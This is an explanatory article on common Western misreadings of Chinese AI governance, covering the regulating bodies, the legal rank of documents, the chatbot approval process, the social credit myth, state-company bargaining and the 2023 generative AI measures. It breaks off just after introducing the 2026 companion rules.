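# Common Western misunderstandings of Chinese AI governance and how they distort risk assessment

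## How China governs AI: the bodies and the documents

China regulates artificial intelligence piecemeal, through ministry rules for particular products, a few clauses in national laws, technical standards that companies test against, party directives that set the overall direction, and many local experiments. Its first major binding rules on algorithms date from December 2021, early by international standards. Western (US and European) officials, analysts, journalists and companies have since formed views of this system, mostly from translations, and some of those views are wrong.

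*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes two mistakes that are common in foreign commentary. Commentators can make either one without reading the rules. The first is to dismiss the rules because Xi Jinping and the Communist Party can ignore them. The second is to use the rules to support one side of a domestic debate. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced plans to regulate AI in 2023, he called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation".

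A *misreading* is a claim about Chinese policy, whether alarming or reassuring, that the text or practice contradicts or that goes beyond the evidence. Misreadings do most of their damage in a *threat model*, an explicit account of who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do and what restrains them. An analyst who thinks China's AI rules have no practical effect leaves out a real restraint on companies, while one who mistakes a professor's draft for a statute adds a restraint that does not exist. "Western" describes only where these readers work, and several of the best corrections come from Western analysts, including Sheehan.

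### Who does what

The party leadership sits at the top and consists of Xi, the Politburo and the larger Central Committee. It sets priorities and leaves most of the drafting to others. In 2025 the Politburo held its first dedicated meeting on AI since 2018, according to *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI. The National People's Congress (NPC) is the legislature, and its Standing Committee does the regular work of passing laws. The State Council, roughly a cabinet, issues regulations and national plans and sends bills to the legislature.

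The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does most of the regulating of chatbots and online algorithms. Its original job was controlling online content, and its rules reflect that. Sheehan found that the CAC typically gets an issue onto the leadership's agenda, writes the draft, borrows experts from other ministries' think tanks, and brings those ministries in as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in enforcement.

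The other ministries come in where their own business begins:

- The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 national AI plan and set up ethics committees. It did not sign the first two sets of algorithm rules.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology signed both. It also supervises an influential think tank, the China Academy for Information and Communication Technology.
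- The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, signed both as well.
- The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-intelligence, and now issues public warnings about AI. In March 2026 it published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on the risks of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. The national cybersecurity emergency team had put out its own warning a week earlier, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* recounts.

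The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, became involved in AI governance late but gained influence quickly. It was listed second of the seven agencies that signed the July 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC. Signature order is one measure of bureaucratic influence in China, and *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) interprets the NDRC's position as a sign that growth had become more important relative to control. NDRC officials have also recently been the ones briefing the press on AI legislation.

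TC260 is a committee that writes technical standards for cybersecurity and AI. It has close ties to the CAC, and its output has become a substitute for new binding rules. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and instead maintained its influence through TC260's yearly framework document. Other bodies also write standards, and China had formulated nearly 200 key ones for the AI sector by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

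Provinces and cities fund AI and also try out rules for it. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Ng counted six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks). Most of the provisions promote the industry, though some cover ethics and safety testing. Beijing often lets a locality test a policy before adopting it nationally. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, describes current local AI legislation as a trial run for later national rules on AI safety.

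### How a rule takes shape

Sheehan's 2023 paper is still the standard account of how these bodies produce a rule. Sheehan broke finished regulations into their terms and requirements and traced each one to its origin. The result is a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT. Party ideology and Xi's stated priorities then determine what sort of problem it is. Next, scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over remedies. Finally, the bureaucracy writes some of their proposals into regulation. A proposal may move back and forth between layers.

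Two cases illustrate the third layer. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms began as an attempt to stop news apps from setting the public agenda, but they came to include protections for workers scheduled by algorithms because academics and journalists had documented the lives of food delivery riders. The official term for synthetic media, "deep synthesis", came into use because the technology company Tencent offered it as an alternative to the politically toxic "deepfakes".

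Sheehan saw no sign that Xi was managing the details. State media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so for the AI rules, which also lacked the uncompromising style of policies he had driven personally, such as "zero COVID". That evidence stops in mid-2023, and the leadership's interest has grown since. Besides the Politburo session, Xi attended the country's main AI conference for the first time in July 2026, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted, but his attendance is poor evidence about who drafts the rules. The third layer may also have narrowed, since Geopolitechs, writing later than Sheehan, judged that much of the academic debate seemed to have little influence on policy.

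### Which documents bind

China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* divides Chinese law into four formal levels, from highest to lowest: the constitution; the 200 or so laws passed by the NPC and its Standing Committee; State Council regulations, alongside judicial interpretations and military regulations; and ministry rules and local regulations. Most of what foreigners call "China's AI laws" belongs to the lowest level. Many other documents rank below these four levels and impose no direct legal duty on companies, though some are very influential.

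| Kind of document | Issuer | Force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding, below only the constitution | Cybersecurity Law, with AI provisions since the 2025 amendment |
| State Council regulation | State Council | Binding, below laws | Network Data Security Regulations (2024), with a duty to secure AI training data |
| Ministry measures | One or more ministries | Binding, below both of the above | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) |
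| Technical standard | TC260 and other standards bodies | Usually voluntary, but regulators test against it | Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services (2024) |
| Plan or "opinions" | State Council, party Central Committee | Political direction to officials | New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) |
| Draft for comment | The body preparing the rule | None | Draft on humanlike AI companions (December 2025) |
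| Scholars' proposal | Universities, institutes | None | Expert drafts of a national AI law |

AI entered the Cybersecurity Law through an amendment that was still a bill when Singh (2025) reported on it in *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* in October 2025. The Standing Committee passed it later that month, and it took effect in January 2026. The provisions on AI are brief and general. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported in August that a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, so AI may enter that law by amendment too.

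The rank of a Chinese legal document depends on who issued it, and its title is a poor guide. Teaching slides from the University of Würzburg list "Regulation", "Provision" and "Measure" as typical names for State Council regulations, but ministries use some of the same words for their own rules. Scholars' proposals can be even harder to place because they copy the form of a statute. One such draft, translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is not binding, although it has numbered articles under which developers "shall assess and explain the safety risks of AI products and services".

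A document's political weight can also differ from its legal rank. A 2020 outline from the party's Central Committee was the first party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. It created no duty for any company, yet binding rules on both subjects followed within two years. Unlike American courts, Chinese courts cannot strike down a law. Lower-ranking rules are instead checked against higher-ranking ones through a filing procedure called "recording and review", which NPC Observer's *Amendments to China’s “Statutory Constitution” of Lawmaking* (2023) describes as the mechanism for enforcing the hierarchy.

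### From development to release: a chatbot

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require no licence to train a model, and they exempt firms and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules therefore hardly apply to a Hangzhou company that has trained a chatbot but not offered it to the public there.

The duties start when the company wants to offer its service to the public. Services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", which in practice covers almost any public chatbot, need a security self-assessment and an entry in the CAC's algorithm registry. Ng explained that the self-assessment largely follows TC260's February 2024 document, which sorts the risks into five categories. The company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model,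 and get acceptable answers to 90 percent. The model should also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones.

The company then files a registry entry describing how it trained and deployed the algorithm and which datasets it used. A shortened version becomes public. Sheehan reported that some companies had to make more than five registry filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. The generative service needs a further filing, which goes to the provincial office of the CAC and then to the national one. Officials also examine the model's behaviour. Singer and Sheehan describe specialised CAC teams whose audits focused on how models answer politically sensitive questions.

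For a public chatbot, "filing" (备案) works much more like permission than the simple notice the word suggests, because the service cannot properly open until the CAC has accepted it. The CAC accepted 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. A smaller firm that builds its app on another company's accepted model only has to register locally.

After launch, the company must label the chatbot's output with visible notices and file metadata, under rules in force since September 2025. If the company gives the chatbot a personality and markets it as a companion, further ministry measures apply.

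So the required tests apply at public release and deal mainly with content and data. Ng observed that if regulators came to worry about other risks, such as AI help with biological weapons, they could add tests for them to the existing self-assessment without building anything new. As of Ng's 2024 talk, they had set no concrete tests of that kind.

### From the 2017 plan to December 2026

- **July 2017.** The State Council publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan, which sets the goal of global AI leadership by 2030.
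- **December 2021.** The CAC and three other agencies issue the rules on recommendation algorithms and create the registry.
- **November 2022.** The deep synthesis rules appear, five days before ChatGPT.
- **June and July 2023.** The State Council announces work on a national AI law. The Interim Measures on generative AI follow, softer than the April draft.
- **February 2024.** TC260 publishes its test document for generative AI.
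- **March 2025.** The CAC and other regulators adopt the labelling rules.
- **October 2025.** The Standing Committee adds AI to the Cybersecurity Law.
- **April 2026.** The CAC and four other agencies issue measures on humanlike AI companions, which a University of Cologne blog calls the first dedicated national rules of their kind in the world.
- **September and October 2026.** TC260 releases version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and new Chinese export controls on AI follow.
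- **6 November 2026.** The Standing Committee ratifies the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in the first eight years. Chinese leaders loosened the rules when they thought the country was behind in AI and the economy was weak, and tightened them when they felt strong on both counts. The pattern rests on very few cycles, and Singer and Sheehan say it gave no clear prediction for 2025, when Chinese AI looked strong but the economy did not.

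China had no unified national AI law as of 4 November 2026, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report from Caixin, one of the country's main business news outlets. The day before, an NDRC official had promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. Official statements earlier in 2026 also announced only faster work. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), published in May, summarises the State Council's plan for the year, which mentions comprehensive AI legislation in its preface. An NDRC spokesman said much the same in July.

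### Telling an error from an open dispute

The claim that China has a comprehensive AI law is false, as anyone can establish by checking who issued the document in question, when, and with what status. The claim that Beijing has shelved its AI law is harder to assess, because some evidence supports it. The legislative plans dropped the 2023 wording about a standalone statute, and in April 2025 Zhou Guangquan, a senior NPC official, saw no immediate urgency for one, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the expert drafts, interpreted the same change of wording as a sign that the approach was evolving towards updates across many laws rather than stalling, according to the summary of Zhang's essays in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

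The dispute was open in 2025, since both sides had read the documents and the documents were inconclusive. Statements made in 2026 have weakened the case that Beijing gave up on the law, but they do not settle whether the outcome will be one statute or several. Claiming in 2025 that Beijing had abandoned the law went beyond the evidence and was therefore a misreading under the definition above, but saying that the law might be years away was not.

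The same questions help check most claims about Chinese AI policy: who issued the document, when, what its legal status is, how the Chinese text is worded, and what officials and companies have done in practice. Dates matter because even careful work can quickly become outdated. Sheehan's paper analysed the April 2023 draft on generative AI and came out on 10 July of that year, days before the final version replaced the draft. Claims about motive most often remain unsettled after these checks, since state media are reliable on what the legislature passed and when, but much less reliable on why.

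## Treating the party, ministries, cities and companies as one actor

Much foreign writing on Chinese AI makes "China" or "Beijing" the subject of nearly every sentence, as in "Beijing scores its citizens", "Beijing trains a model" or "Beijing collects the data". This shorthand does little harm until a writer reasons from it, for instance by assuming that a system one city has tested now covers the country, or that the police can see whatever Alibaba can see. The resulting threat model has a single actor with the party's aims, the police's files, the money of some thirty provinces and the big technology companies' engineers, and it leaves out any friction among these bodies.

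### The research against a single actor

Specialists on Chinese politics began to challenge this view in the 1980s, when the economic reforms gave foreign scholars access to Chinese ministries. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg used that access to study the energy sector. Their 1988 book *Policy Making in China* described a state that does much of its business by negotiation, a model that became known as *fragmented authoritarianism*.

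*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) explains why Chinese government bodies bargain with one another. Below the very top, an official with a project often needs the agreement of several bodies, none of which can give orders to the rest. Any of them can delay the project, so they bargain. The post-Mao reforms increased this bargaining because local governments gained money from outside the central budget and leaders became less likely to purge or demote officials who had argued for a losing proposal.

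The evidence came from interviews, mostly in economic agencies, with officials as senior as vice-ministers. Lieberthal, who wrote the volume's introduction, sorted the Chinese state into six clusters of bureaucracies and conceded that the model rested overwhelmingly on one of them. Contributors who studied personnel management, schools and the army found much less bargaining there, and no scholar had enough access to the civilian security services to say anything useful about them. No rule seriously limited what the top leaders could decide as a group. People who cite fragmented authoritarianism as proof that Beijing is weak overlook these points.

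Later scholars extended the model, but some began to doubt it as Xi Jinping centralised power after 2012. Mertha's *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009) added journalists, non-governmental organisations and minor officials to those who could join the bargaining. An essay from The Japan Forum on International Relations later tested the model on military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between the civilian economy and the armed forces, which Xi has overseen since 2017 as chair of a new central commission. Even there, the essay could not establish that bargaining had ended, because the economic planners, the supervisors of state companies and the military did not appear to want the same things.

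The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* offers a rival account, in which the leadership sets broad goals and deliberately leaves its agents room to pursue them, within unwritten limits that everybody understands. The two accounts are hard to tell apart from outside because both predict that ministries and companies will do different things at the same time. Their predictions differ only when the leadership cares a great deal about the result.

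In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) used company filings, government contracts, policy documents and a few interviews to study 15 firms that the science ministry had named "AI national champions", including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. They found that the state owned an average of 6.17 percent of these firms at the end of 2024. The average is a poor summary because ten of the 15 had no state equity, while Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, had 41.6 percent.

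Martin Beraja and other economists are known for arguing that autocracy helps AI development. They found that Chinese firms become more innovative after winning public-security contracts, which they attributed largely to the surveillance data the firms gain access to. Cheng and Lim read one such contract, which required the facial-recognition company Yitu to give the Shanghai railway police the source code it wrote for the project, return all the data and delete its own copies. A contract for government cloud services in Sichuan set a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value if Huawei failed to return the data and destroy its copies. Cheng and Lim suggest that the extra patents come instead from customising products for the police.

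Two contracts are weak evidence for that. They record what the firms promised, and Cheng and Lim acknowledge that informal sharing may continue anyway. Access may also vary with the kind of data. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that one firm at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai said it had free access to health data covering roughly 300 million patients a year.

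Cheng and Lim's argument is stronger for cities. In 2022 Wuhan allowed Baidu to run driverless taxis, although no national law settled who would be liable for a crash. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there, and that year one collided with a pedestrian. In Shenzhen, the delivery company Meituan started commercial drone trials in 2021 and got the national aviation regulator's approval in 2023. Local officials advance partly by showing growth and new technology, so they compete for companies, and they can do so by enforcing rules less strictly. An analyst who treats China as a single disciplined state will tend to miss the risk of accidents caused by city governments rushing to allow new technology.

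Chen and Xu's *State, society, and market* (*Computer Law & Security Review*, 2025) draws on laws, technical standards and company codes. One of its two cases is China's limits on children's time online, which began with video games in 2005 and now extend to generative AI. Parents wanted stricter rules, and companies supplied some of their own. ByteDance put verified users under 14 on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, into a mode that allows 40 minutes of use a day and none between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Tencent and the video company Kuaishou helped draft a standard on AI apps for children. Chen and Xu conclude that China built the system because many people in Chinese society wanted it, not out of fear for the regime.

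That is convincing for children's screen time, where parents and the party want much the same thing. It is less informative about what happens when they disagree, and we cannot tell from a list of the bodies that drafted a standard whose view would have won. Chen and Xu accept that politically sensitive areas need separate study.

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026), a synthesis of published research and reporting, cites the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The government provides power stations, long-distance transmission lines, data centres in the western provinces and a guaranteed minimum of demand for Chinese-made chips. Companies compete within these conditions, as do provinces and cities, in an arrangement Yu calls "managed pluralism". Ownership figures don't capture this kind of state influence, because a government that plans the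 electricity supply and steers state-linked data centres away from Nvidia's chips can shape what an AI company does without owning shares in it.

### How scattered schemes became one social credit score

The social credit system is the best-known case of Western observers mistaking many actors for one. In June 2014 the State Council published an outline for building such a system by 2020, in response to years of complaints about fake goods, unsafe food, unpaid debts and officials who broke their word. The outline called on agencies to keep and share records on the conduct of companies, officials, courts and citizens, and to reward the trustworthy and penalise the rest. It did not propose a single numerical score for every citizen.

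Several separate things were then called "social credit". The Supreme People's Court kept a blacklist of people who had defied court judgments, usually by not paying a debt, and barred them from flights and high-speed trains. Ministries kept lists for the industries they regulated. A few towns experimented with points. In the most famous, Rongcheng in Shandong, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose them through their behaviour. Ant, the payments company linked to Alibaba, had launched a commercial score called Sesame Credit in 2015, which rewarded users of its app with perks such as rentals without a deposit.

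Foreign reports often combined real parts of separate social credit programs into one system. They took the numerical score from Sesame Credit and the city of Rongcheng, the travel bans from the courts, the national scale from the State Council's outline and the cameras from the police, and described an AI that watches 1.4 billion people and scores each of them out of a thousand. This account had reached the White House by October 2018, when Vice President Mike Pence said in a speech that China's rulers aimed to put in place "an Orwellian system" by 2020, built on a social credit score.

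In *China's digital paradox*, written for the Berlin think tank MERICS soon after the 2020 deadline, Brussee found the system fragmented and "almost entirely driven by humans and low-tech digitalization". Many departments lacked money and skilled staff, and passed information around in handwritten notes and chat messages. Cities that served as national models claimed to hold billions of pieces of data, most of them irrelevant or of low quality. Local officials had good reason to exaggerate because their superiors reward favourable reports, and foreign observers saw these claims too. Brussee also asks why Beijing would want a single score, which few reporters had asked. An official could learn almost nothing from a number that mixes tax evasion, jaywalking and bad debts.

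Brussee complains partly that the imaginary social credit score drew attention away from Project Sharp Eyes, a real and more invasive programme to cover key public spaces with video cameras. Brussee attributes the different speeds of such projects to political urgency, the number of things an official has to track, and the number of regions and departments involved. Some forms of political surveillance moved quickly because they were urgent and fairly narrow, while social credit stalled because it needed almost every ministry and city to pool its records. An analyst who believed in the score therefore overrated the risk from social credit and neglected the risk from Sharp Eyes.

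Companies were another obstacle. *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, cites a 2019 *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. The scheme was Baihang Credit, a company set up under the central bank's guidance to pool records of online lending. Baihang was part of financial credit reporting, which is related to but separate from the blacklists that foreigners have regularly confused with it. Ding attributes the refusal to commercial concerns, since the data were among the firms' most valuable property and government departments had a record of looking after data badly. He treats the episode, along with the companies' habit of pushing back against draft AI rules, as evidence that Chinese technology companies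 routinely resist the government.

### The European ban on social scoring

The imagined system seems to have influenced European law. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would ban public authorities from using AI for general social scoring. Brussee thought Western depictions of China appeared to have inspired the clause. The Act does not mention China, so this is an inference, but a reasonable one given how prominent the story was at the time.

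The final version, which the EU adopted in 2024, is broader than the proposal, because it covers private companies as well as public authorities. The ban has applied since February 2025. It concerns AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or their personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted. Such scoring is illegal if it leads to either of two results:

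- people suffer bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from;
- people suffer bad treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to what they did.

A European copy of the Chinese system would mostly fall outside this ban. The Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and a court's list of debtors needs only that kind of software. Keeping a debtor off a train looks like bad treatment in an unrelated setting, but the ban does not cover it when clerks do it with a simple database.

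The ban addresses practices within Europe, where governments had built their own scoring systems before the Act existed. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch programme that combined records from many agencies to flag possible benefit fraud. The Dutch tax authority had also selected childcare benefit claims for checking with a risk model that included nationality. It wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Lawyers could argue about whether the ban would have covered either scheme, since it leaves room for lawful assessments made for a specific purpose. The ban's proportionality test fits both schemes better than its test for unrelated settings. A private insurer that priced life cover using an AI score built from customers' shopping habits would be an obvious candidate for the ban.

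The case for the ban rests on the danger that any administration with large databases can let a person's conduct in one part of life affect how they are treated in all the others. That case holds whatever happens in Rongcheng. The mistaken account of the ban's origin harmed European views of China more than it harmed the law.

### How far the correction holds

Examples of refusals, minority stakes and improvising cities can lead a reader to the opposite error of treating Alibaba or Tencent as roughly as independent of its government as an American company. The usual reply is that every large Chinese firm has a party committee. Ding mocks commentators who think this settles the question, and the party's own constitution partly supports Ding. It gives party committees in state-owned companies the power to discuss and decide major matters, but gives party organisations in private companies the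 lesser task of guiding the firm and seeing that it obeys the law. We can therefore infer little about who makes decisions in a private AI company from the existence of a committee.

Cheng and Lim describe stronger channels of influence. State bodies have bought "golden shares", often just 1 percent of a company, that carry special rights such as a veto over the direction of investment or the choice of executives. A fund controlled by the CAC holds such stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. A subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile owns about 12 percent of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, which lets it nominate a director who also sits on the committee that advises on strategy and large investments. Personal ties are another channel. Cheng and Lim cite research that found only five founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had no formal link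 to the party-state.

The 6.17 percent figure is a good measure of ownership but not of influence. Cheng and Lim know this, but they still describe the relationship as collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic", which goes beyond their evidence. Their evidence fits a narrower claim, that the state leaves daily management to the companies but keeps some control over large decisions. Ownership is also changing. Graylin and colleagues note that DeepSeek, which Cheng and Lim had presented as a private company, was partly state-owned by mid-2026. They also report that central and local governments are seeking stakes in start-ups, and that founders who plan to sell abroad often resist because a state shareholder puts off foreign customers and regulators. If founders can resist, they have some bargaining power with the state.

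The National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives some grounds for treating Chinese companies and the state as one actor. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. This creates a duty to help, but it does not make every company an arm of the intelligence services, as the alarmed reading claims, and it is not evidence that the services have asked any particular company for anything. The law's protections are weak, however. The reassuring reading relies on the words "in accordance with the law" and on a neighbouring article that requires the services to respect citizens' rights, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute, and a company could hardly contest a secret request in public.

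It is sensible to assume that the security services can get specific data from a Chinese company when they want it badly enough, but not that all the company's data flows to them all the time. Alibaba and Tencent's refusals to share loan data have little bearing on this, because the two companies were refusing a credit bureau. There is no comparable public record of a large Chinese firm refusing the Ministry of State Security, and the gap in the evidence that Lieberthal identified largely remains. Outsiders would be unlikely to hear of such a refusal if it happened.

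Ant's share offering shows how quickly power can shift from a company to the state. In the autumn of 2020, Ant was about to raise some 37 billion dollars by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been a world record. It had arranged around 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, leaving banks with most of the risk. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, publicly accused China's financial regulators of stifling innovation. Four regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported, citing Chinese officials, that Xi had personally ordered the halt.

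People still disagree about the motive. The regulators had a respectable case about financial risk, which they had been making for some time without much success, and the speech may have determined the timing. Whatever the reason, later events undercut the most popular example of corporate resistance. Alibaba's refusal was real, but it lasted only until the state applied more pressure. In September 2021 Ant's consumer-credit service, Huabei, announced that it was starting to report its users' borrowing to the central bank's credit database. The scheme differed from the one Alibaba had reportedly rebuffed, but it involved much the same kind of information.

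### Export limits and the labs that felt no pressure

The events of 2026 are harder to interpret because they are still going on. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in early July, draws on three unnamed sources to describe a month of meetings between officials and technology companies. The commerce ministry led the meetings, the state planning agency took part, and the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Officials also raised the idea of restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The sources did not know when or whether any limits would take effect.

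Later that month, leaders of Chinese labs told Alvin Wang Graylin at the Shanghai conference that they faced no government pressure to close their models. Graylin thought the labs might not yet know about the planned restriction, officials might disagree among themselves, or the restriction might be narrower than a general move away from open models.

The commerce ministry published its proposals on 16 October, and they favour the last of these. They would control 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, and would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports wide exemptions. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Anything already public through an open release or an academic paper would stay outside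 the controls, and other open-source exports would get simplified licences. The public had until 15 November to comment, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of publication.

Ignorance is the least likely explanation for Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, since Reuters reported that all three attended the meetings. Officials may disagree with one another, as they commonly have over the past forty years. The lab leaders' statements are weak evidence, because they were speaking to a foreign visitor at a government-organised event and a growing share of their revenue comes from customers abroad, who would not welcome talk of a cut-off. They may also have been truthfully answering a narrower question, since a ministry can draft limits on future exports without asking anyone to withdraw models already released.

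Treating China as one actor could have led to two opposite mistakes that summer. A reader of the Reuters report could conclude that Beijing had decided to lock up Chinese AI, while a visitor to the conference could conclude that the government had no such plans. The commerce ministry was working on something in between, with exemptions that suit companies that earn money overseas. It is unclear from the public record whether the companies won those exemptions by lobbying or the ministry wanted them all along.

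### When the state overrides and when it bargains

These cases differ in what the state needed from the company. Halting Ant's listing took a few regulators and one announcement, and Ant only had to stop. The same is true of the April 2026 order for Meta to unwind its two-billion-dollar purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. Getting loan data required continuing cooperation. A credit bureau needs complete, accurate records month after month, and a company that dislikes the arrangement can delay, send poor data or argue about security without openly defying anyone.

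Lieberthal and Lampton's contributors found that lower officials carry out clear, detailed orders and all but ignore vague ones, and that they comply less when leaders seem hesitant or divided. Bargaining flourished where money or other tangible resources were at stake and the policy left some leeway. Most AI policy fits that description, since Chinese leaders want both fast growth and tight control, and the agencies involved weigh the two differently.

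This evidence suggests that the state is likely to override a company when the leadership is united and considers the matter urgent, when one or two agencies can act alone, and when the order is to stop doing something. It is more likely to bargain when it needs the company's continuing effort or expertise, when several ministries or provinces have to cooperate, and when coercion would reduce growth or foreign revenue. Companies can refuse, but they bargain knowing that the state can revoke that freedom, given its golden shares and board seats and what happened to Ant.

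Nearly all the evidence of bargaining comes from ordinary times and from economic or social policy. A war over Taiwan, or a serious AI accident that the leadership saw as a threat to its rule, would push the party, ministries, cities and companies to act together and quickly. The refusals of 2019 would then be a poor guide to what Alibaba or Tencent could withhold. But the social credit system stalled because it lacked things like clean data and agencies used to working together, and even in a crisis, orders could not produce these quickly.

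## Mistaking drafts and plans for binding rules, and misjudging what the rules cost

Much of the bargaining between Chinese companies and regulators happens in the weeks after a ministry publishes a draft for comment. The draft has no legal force, but foreigners may know it better than the rule that replaces it. Translations and analyses of drafts often appear within days, as Sheehan noted in 2023. The final version comes out months later and often gets less coverage. Readers who stop at the draft can misjudge how much the rules cost Chinese companies. American politicians then cite those costs, or their supposed absence, when they argue about regulating AI at home.

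### The generative AI measures of 2023

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May, and issued the final measures with six other agencies on 10 July. Sun and Zeng compare the two texts in detail in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and attribute several of the changes to legal experts and to companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

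The training data clause shows the difference best. The draft required providers to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Developers train large models on huge numbers of web pages, many of which contain errors, so a literal reading would have made almost every chatbot illegal. Sheehan called the draft's demand for truth and accuracy "a potentially insurmountable hurdle". The final text requires providers to "employ effective measures to increase the quality of training data" (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, English text from AGORA, 2023).

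Sun and Zeng describe this as a move from a duty about outcomes to a duty about conduct. Under the draft, a company with false statements in its training data would have broken the rule however careful it had been. Under the final measures, it breaks the rule only if it has not taken effective steps to improve the data. The CAC changed the clause on the accuracy of a chatbot's answers in the same way, and it rewrote much else:

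| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public in mainland China cannot use the service |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it; no deadline |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
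| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Fines set by the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Core socialist values | Output must "reflect" them | Providers and users must "uphold" them |

The three-month retraining deadline would have been expensive. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) pointed out that developers would have had to retrain models off schedule, including older versions they still supported, and that the burden would have been especially heavy for open-source developers. The CAC dropped the deadline, but the final text still lists retraining among the ways to correct a model, so Sun and Zeng go slightly too far in presenting the final duty as merely stopping and removing the content.

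The Library of Congress (2023) noted the missing fine in its summary of the changes. Regulators can still suspend a service and impose penalties under the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws that the measures cite, so it is easy to read too much into the omission.

The research exemption is harder to interpret. In English, the draft appears to regulate the "research, development, and use" of generative AI in addition to public services. The Chinese sentence can also be read as covering research and development only when they serve the public. So an analyst who concluded in April that Beijing was about to regulate laboratory research may have been wrong about the draft as well as the law.

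MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI* counted the measures among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history, and argued that this was because the CAC had rarely regulated a technology in which China was competing so directly with the United States. American export controls of October 2022 had already made it harder for Chinese firms to buy advanced chips, and a strict rule would have added to their problems. By 4 September, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly received approval to offer their services to the public, whereas an analyst who took the draft literally would have expected no approvals.

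### The companion rules of 2026

The CAC published its draft rules on AI companions on 27 December 2025. It issued the final rules with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

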